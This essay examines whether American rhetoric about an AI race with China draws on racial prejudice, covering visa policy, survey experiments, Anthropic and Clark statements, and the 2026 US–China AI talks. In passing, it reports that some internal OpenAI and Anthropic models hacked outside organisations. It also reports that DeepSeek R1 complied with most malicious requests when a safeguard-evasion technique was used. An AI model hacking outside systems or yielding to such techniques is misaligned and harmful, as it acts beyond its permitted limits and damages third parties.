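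The largest recent measure is a rule the Department of Homeland Security published in July 2026 to replace open-ended stays for foreign students with fixed ones. The administration said the rule would combat visa fraud and strengthen national security, according to Quaggin's *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* (2026). Under the terms described in The Express Tribune's *US to tighten visa rules for foreign students, exchange visitors and journalists* (2026), students from every country would get at most four years before they had to apply for an extension. Only the section on journalists singled out Chinese nationals, who would get 90 days while other foreign journalists would get 240. The rule nevertheless worried Chinese students in particular, according to Chen's *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (2026).

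The rule has not taken effect. Judge Dennis Saylor postponed it on 14 September, a day before it was due to start, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. judge blocks new stay limits for foreign students, journalists* (2026). On 16 November he struck it down as "arbitrary" and noted that it would keep students from staying long enough to complete a doctorate. 中国侨网's *特朗普拟限缩国际学生与记者签证期限 联邦法官裁定驳回* (2026) adds that the administration has appealed.

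### What these measures have to do with AI

The direct connection to AI is weak. Neither the 2018 fact sheet nor Olsen's speech mentions it. The fact sheet mentions 5G networks, and Olsen's examples of stolen technology were semiconductors and seeds. Cotton's bill and Rubio's revocations are more closely related, since both targeted technical subjects, which include AI.

The measures do reflect a belief also found in talk of an AI race, that China intends to take over the industries of the future. John Demers, who led the China Initiative when it began, said that China wanted American brainpower for its "planned economic dominance". Feigenbaum and McCorduck had written much the same about Japan. An official who holds this belief may worry about both AI and Chinese graduate students without either worry causing the other.

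Officials' openly racial remarks in these years were not always about technology. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the State Department, said that the United States would for the first time have "a great power competitor that is not Caucasian", although Japan had been one in 1941. Zhao quotes the remark as racist, and it fits McInerney's account of a contest between kinds of people better than most of her own examples do, but Skinner was talking about China's power in general.

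### Experiments on American readers

Most Chinese Americans think the US–China rivalry affects how people treat them. In a 2024 survey by the Committee of 100 and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 65 per cent said poor relations between the two countries had made other Americans treat them worse. Sixty-one per cent said the same of the language American news media use about China. Respondents can describe how strangers treat them but can't know the strangers' reasons. Anti-Asian hate crimes also rose sharply during the pandemic, when politicians were blaming China for the virus as well as for spying and unfair trade.

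Survey experiments can separate these causes. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, then compare the groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the texts.

In 2021 the political scientist Robert Ralston surveyed more than 1,200 Americans. Some read that the United States was declining relative to China in economic strength, military strength or prestige, while a control group did not. Those who read about China's military rise scored 4 per cent higher on a scale of resentment towards Asian Americans. Ralston calls the effects modest, but they are notable because his texts blamed nobody and did not mention Asian Americans.

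The article in The Diplomat describes its authors' own experiment, which came closer to a practical decision. Around 2,000 Americans read short news items, the last of which was a randomly chosen item about China. They then rated 18 fictitious applicants for an entry-level job. Each applicant had a name, a photograph, qualifications and a birthplace in the United States.

After reading about Chinese espionage, participants rated Chinese American applicants lower on qualities such as friendliness and trustworthiness when the job offered something to steal (marketing analyst or IT specialist for a government contractor), but not when the job was teaching American history. Reading bad news about China's domestic policies, such as its regulation of religion, did not change any applicant's ratings.

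Participants who read about Chinese spies also rated Russian Americans lower. A purely racial explanation doesn't easily account for this, because Russian Americans are mostly white. It seems more likely that the story made people suspicious of anyone they associated with a hostile state. Chinese Americans can still suffer from that suspicion, and a face or surname usually triggers it.

In *COVID-19, Perceived Foreign Interference, and Anti-Chinese Sentiment*, Tan and Tao (2024) also found that the content of the message mattered. They surveyed 544 Australians and 597 Americans in 2021 and again in 2022. In the first round, half were told that some people say the Chinese government covered up the virus for months. This had no detectable effect on how warmly they felt towards people of Chinese heritage, but most participants must have already heard the accusation many times by mid-2021. Tan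 and Tao cite an earlier experiment in which stressing the virus's link to China did worsen attitudes to Asian Americans.

In the second round, half the respondents read that some people say Beijing has tried to extend its influence "through its ties to the Chinese community". Average trust in Chinese Australians, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.13 among those who read this and 3.37 among those who did not. For Chinese Americans the figures were 3.38 and 3.52. Tan and Tao treat both differences as real, but the American one narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.08). They also conclude that Australians are more sensitive to such messages, but the difference between the two effects is small enough to be due to chance.

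The message in the second round was the kind that McInerney warns against, but average trust stayed above the neutral point in both countries.

*Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* analysed CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020 and found that both channels increasingly portrayed China as a threat. Fox more often described threats to the United States, and CNN threats to other countries and peoples. In a preregistered experiment, both kinds of story increased support for hawkish policy and resentment of Asian Americans, especially among Republicans. If this is right, sympathetic reports about China's victims abroad can also harm Asian Americans. This seems to conflict with the job experiment, where stories about China's domestic policies did no harm. But the two experiments used different stories and measured different things, so both results may be correct.

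He and Xie (2022), in *The moral filter of patriotic prejudice*, have the best evidence on whether Americans see Chinese people as a race or as citizens of a rival state. In May 2021 they showed about 4,000 Americans photographs of the same man, described as living in Beijing, Tokyo or New York. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated his trustworthiness at 4.79 when he was said to live in Beijing, 5.10 for Tokyo and 5.12 for New York. On average, then, they marked him down for living in China and not for looking East Asian. But in counties that had voted heavily for Donald Trump in 2016, people rated all three versions about equally, and lower than people elsewhere rated the Tokyo and New York versions.

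People who saw China as a greater threat trusted the man in Beijing less. The researchers He and Xie take this as a sign that fear of China feeds prejudice. But people who already distrust Chinese people may find China more threatening. Because the researchers did not assign anyone's fears at random, the effect could run in either direction, or both.

### How Chinese state media use American racism

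American racism can also affect opinion in China. In *Anti-Asian Racism and the Racial Politics of U.S.-China Great Power Rivalry*, Kim (2022) found that coverage of anti-Asian discrimination in two official newspapers, the *People's Daily* and the *Global Times*, jumped in 2020. In March 2022 he ran a survey experiment with 2,007 adults in mainland China. One group read a text, based on real articles, which said Washington was using the "Yellow Peril" to prepare for a confrontation with China. A second group read that American racism made American criticism of China hypocritical. A control group read about pandas moving into new enclosures in Chengdu.

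The Yellow Peril text raised support for hawkish foreign policy by about 2 percentage points and hostility to white people by about 4. The hypocrisy text had no significant effect on foreign policy views, but it raised support for China's political system by about 3 points. In the abstract of the published version, *Anti-Asian Racism and the Rise of Hawkish Mass Opinion in China*, Kim writes that the official narratives in general made people more hawkish, a broader claim than the dissertation's results support.

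The Yellow Peril text also told readers that the United States had 800 overseas bases, half of them encircling China, and had planned a naval blockade. Those claims could make readers more hawkish even without any mention of race. Kim acknowledges that his texts combined several elements and suggests that later experiments separate them.

The experiment gives Americans who want to avoid a war a practical reason to care about racism at home. It also puts critics of that racism in an uncomfortable position, because Chinese state media can use their complaints whether or not they are accurate. Part of the Yellow Peril text came from an American activist's article that the *Global Times* had quoted.

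### Talk about AI itself

Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had moved into AI, left the American AI company Anthropic in September 2025 after less than a year and joined Google DeepMind. In a post on his website, he attributed about 40 per cent of the decision to Anthropic's statements on China, especially a recent one that he said had called the country an "adversarial nation". He added that he believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with the phrase.

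This is one man's account, and he kept most of his other reasons private. McInerney's recommendations would allow the phrase he objected to, because it describes a state and doesn't mention ancestry, yet he found it hard to stay. Companies that follow her advice on wording may still lose Chinese staff who dislike hearing their country described as an enemy.

None of the experiments above used a message about an AI race, so their relevance depends on how closely their texts resemble one. A warning that China is overtaking the United States in AI is most like Ralston's texts on American decline, which raised resentment slightly. An accusation that Chinese researchers are stealing AI secrets is most like the espionage story, which hurt Chinese American applicants for some jobs. The job experiment also included a story about economic rivalry, which is probably the closest to an AI race, but the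 article on the experiment gives no result for it. All of these studies measured attitudes soon after people read a single text. The effect of hearing such warnings for years could be larger, or smaller if people stop noticing them.

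## How advocates of competition with China answer, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Within days Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) found the opposite reaction at Xinhua, China's state news agency, whose writers celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead.

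Americans had reason to be surprised by R1, which performed competitively with a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals needed. DeepSeek had also trained it on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. But a stereotype may have contributed too, since anyone who thought of Chinese firms as imitators would have been slow to expect a strong model from one of them. This prejudice is hard to separate from fair suspicion, because DeepSeek may have done some copying. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, thought DeepSeek had probably benefited from access to larger models, allegedly including OpenAI's. If the stereotype played a part, it led Americans to underestimate China, whereas McInerney is concerned with exaggerated fear.

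Soon afterwards, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". The fullest defences of competition in the next two years came from Anthropic and its co-founder Jack Clark. Neither mentions McInerney, so they are answering the general charge that fear of China is racial, not her article.

### The regime and the people

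Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in AI. It says it focuses on the CCP as the regime most able to use advanced AI to "cement authoritarianism", and that it does not seek to undermine the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people. It adds that if authoritarian governments lead in AI, their own citizens may suffer too.

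This meets most of McInerney's recommendations. Anthropic criticises a government, attributes that government's conduct to its interest in power, and does not mention Confucius or ancestry. It also credits companies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with helping build the democracies' lead in chips. Taiwan is the most telling example, because someone who divided the world by race or by Huntington's civilisations would put it on China's side.

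The company is less consistent about the word "race". It warns that the word can falsely suggest a finish line, after which one side has won for good, but it also writes that the "race for global AI leadership is in large part a race for compute", meaning computing power. It tends to treat Chinese companies as part of the Party, as when it calls their work "the CCP's AI efforts". It does so because the Party has jurisdiction and control over them, but a company can be subject to a government without sharing its aims.

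Clark made a stronger claim to a House committee in June 2025. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), he said that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders wanted. The claim concerns where people work, not their descent, so it would apply to a Swedish engineer in Beijing but not to a Chinese engineer in California.

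Clark had some evidence for his claim. When Anthropic asked an updated version of R1 to act as an online content moderator, its decisions reflected known CCP restrictions. It also gave harsher ratings to posts that criticised human rights violations by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. This shows political influence on one company's models, but it is far from showing that AI systems "inescapably" reflect governments. Clark also said that AI systems reflect "the societies that build them", which is a looser claim and closer to the cultural explanations that McInerney criticises.

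Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, is less careful than either. In June 2026 he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if Beijing won, "there is no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He did not distinguish China's government from its people in these remarks, but he did not mention culture or ancestry either, and English speakers routinely use a country's name for its government.

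Even advocates who choose their words carefully face the objection that measures aimed at a state also affect people. Anthropic's proposals are milder in this respect than the China Initiative or Rubio's visa revocations. The company wants tighter controls on chips, less Chinese access to American models and more exports of American AI, and it proposes nothing against Chinese students or employees. Still, a chip shortage would slow every Chinese laboratory, including those with no part in surveillance or war.

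Anthropic's language about copying is riskier. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The company says Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models, and calls this "systematic industrial espionage". The accusation may well be accurate, but it resembles the espionage stories that hurt Chinese and Russian American job applicants, so it too could harm people who had nothing to do with the copying.

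### Whether the threat is real

Another answer is that China's AI is dangerous however Americans talk about it. Anthropic's main example is Xinjiang, where state security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders. Anthropic fears that AI will end this need, and that China will export the technology to other autocrats.

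It also argues that AI will change the military balance, and says the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. It raises safety concerns as well, since only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When an American government test used a common technique for getting round safeguards, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

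Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures suggest that the United States can stay ahead, not that China is about to overtake it. Anthropic puts the gap between the two countries' models at several months at least, and says it is small because Chinese laboratories smuggle chips, rent them in foreign data centres and distil American models. If that is right, the danger depends a good deal on American enforcement.

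A racist history does not make any of these claims false. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy. Many Europeans who warned about Japan's growing power in 1900 were racists, but Japan defeated Russia five years later. Researchers can test whether DeepSeek's models refuse malicious requests, and the history of the Yellow Peril has no bearing on the result.

Critics can reply that few claims about China are this easy to check. Nobody can measure what its leaders intend, so people rely on what they already believe. On this view, prejudice is a reason to put less trust in the people who issue the warnings, though it does not make the warnings false.

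There is some evidence that Americans have misjudged China's aims. Transformer notes that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). The government also has not concentrated the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI.

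This evidence weakens the claim that China is racing towards superintelligence much more than it weakens the claims about Xinjiang or the Chinese military, which do not depend on such a race. It also does not show that prejudice caused the mistake. Transformer blames commercial interests and Americans' habit of projecting their own hopes and fears onto China. The scare over Japan's Fifth Generation project shows that Americans can exaggerate an Asian rival's plans, but Americans also wrongly believed that the Soviets were ahead in nuclear weapons. If the imitator stereotype added to the surprise over R1, prejudice can also lead people to underestimate a rival.

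### Japan, the Soviet Union and China

Some people would accept that Americans exaggerate the threat from China but deny that race is the reason, arguing that any powerful rival would alarm Americans. Three countries that have alarmed Americans differ in ways that help to test this argument.

| Country | Asian | Relation to the United States | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1980s | Yes | Ally | Democratic |
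| Soviet Union | Mostly not | Hostile | Authoritarian |
| China, 2020s | Yes | Hostile | Authoritarian |

Americans have talked about China and the Soviet Union in much the same way, which is the best evidence that rivalry, rather than race, explains the warnings about China. But even if the warnings are similar, race might make people readier to believe one about China, or to suspect their neighbours because of it. When Kiron Skinner described China as a competitor "that is not Caucasian", she evidently thought that race made it different from earlier rivals.

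McInerney's comparison of China with Japan is the strongest evidence that race explains American fear of Asian technological rivals. Americans feared Japan even though it was a democracy and an ally, so a country doesn't have to be hostile or a dictatorship to be feared in this way. But the comparison doesn't show that race causes the fear, because both countries also threatened American companies, and that could explain it instead.

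Comparing Japan with the Soviet Union shows the least about the role of race, because the two differ in every column. Americans ranked Japan as the greater threat in a 1989 poll, but that may not be a sign of racial fear, since the Cold War was ending and they had less reason to fear the Soviets than before.

Comparing three countries cannot isolate the effect of race when they differ in so many other ways, so the missing comparison with West Germany would still be needed.

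Chinese officials' language gives the rivalry explanation some further support. Liu and Widder compared how the American government, Xinhua and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. American officials treated Nvidia's chips as a chokepoint that was leaking, and Xinhua's writers treated the export controls as a blockade that had failed. Both described a contest, and Xinhua's writers can hardly have taken that idea from a Western fear of Asians. Ordinary users seemed less interested in the contest. Americans on Reddit discussed Nvidia's share price, and engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

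### Who gains from talk of a race

Other critics of the arms-race story hardly mention race or racism. They argue that American technology companies spread the story because they profit from it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had earlier written about cultural barriers to cooperation on AI, calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks it is dangerous partly because it could come true if enough people act on it.

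An article in Transformer, which draws on a paper its writer co-wrote, gives many examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website on which opponents of a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

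Companies also use the story of a race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says that the United States will stay ahead by denying China chips, while Nvidia has said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both positions suit the companies, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that a shortage would slow, but that does not make either position wrong. Anyone who calls it a genetic fallacy to dismiss an argument because it may have racist origins should also object to dismissing one because it serves a company's interests.

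The commercial explanation is better documented than the racial one, because lobbyists leave records of what they asked for and who paid them. But it does not explain why the story persuades people. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Racial fear might be one reason for that. China's size, its army and the quality of its laboratories are others. Russia would be a less convincing rival whatever Americans thought of Russians, because it has no comparable AI companies.

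### "The Chinese won't pause"

In the summer of 2026 the debate shifted to whether AI developers should slow down. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked outside organisations. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter urging the American government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, the use of AI to build better AI.

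On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). His wording resembles Eric Schmidt's earlier remark about algorithms "inspired by the Chinese", but Bessent was predicting what a rival would do, and one could make the same prediction about the Russians. The larger problem is that he treated his prediction as settled before the two governments had discussed a pause. If Chinese officials reason the same way about Americans, neither side will slow down, and both will think their predictions were correct.

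The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives a reason to doubt the prediction. An AI system that nobody controls could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, so Chinese leaders may want limits for selfish reasons. The think tank also notes that the Trump administration kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks without restricting Chinese models. The administration was evidently willing to hold back American companies without waiting for China, though delaying a release is not the same as pausing development.

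Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown that month in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). So a person can believe in the rivalry and still favour slowing down. People still disagree about how to get China to slow down too. Anthropic argues in its paper that talks on safety go best when the United States has a large lead. Rendall and colleagues think that pursuing such a lead could provoke the race Americans fear, and want the United States to put safety first, even if it must do so alone.

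Around the start of September, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post attacking Anthropic and setting out two principles for talks. The broadcaster said that negotiators should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and that the United States should show that any rules also bind its own companies. The passages that the Center for American Progress quotes do not accuse Americans of racism, unlike the articles behind Kim's Yellow Peril text. Chinese commentators also spoke of a race, saying that Washington had asked for talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026).

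### The talks of September and November 2026

McInerney argues that describing the contest as one between civilisations makes cooperation seem unlikely or impossible. Most American statements in 2026 were about winning rather than civilisations, so the talks that followed only partly test her claim. They are a better test of the broader view that any arms-race rhetoric rules out cooperation.

Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold government talks on AI. On 16 September, eight days after Bessent said the Chinese would not pause, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he was open to discussing "shared risks" with them. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term,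 but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI should launch a major military operation by itself. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. That same week the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the restrictions. In an interview described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed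 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The official who negotiated these agreements had used some of the most alarming language, so rhetoric about an AI race does not make cooperation impossible. But the agreements are modest. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue covers testing models before release and communicating about incidents, with no commitment to slow development. People who believe in a race would be expected to refuse a slowdown, so the rhetoric may have limited what the negotiators could discuss. Mutual distrust and the dispute over chips could have limited the talks just as much.

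The best evidence that the rhetoric does get in the way is an anecdote from 2025. The Trump administration had just published an AI plan whose first line described a race for "global dominance". At a conference in Shanghai, Sacks heard a Chinese participant say that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.
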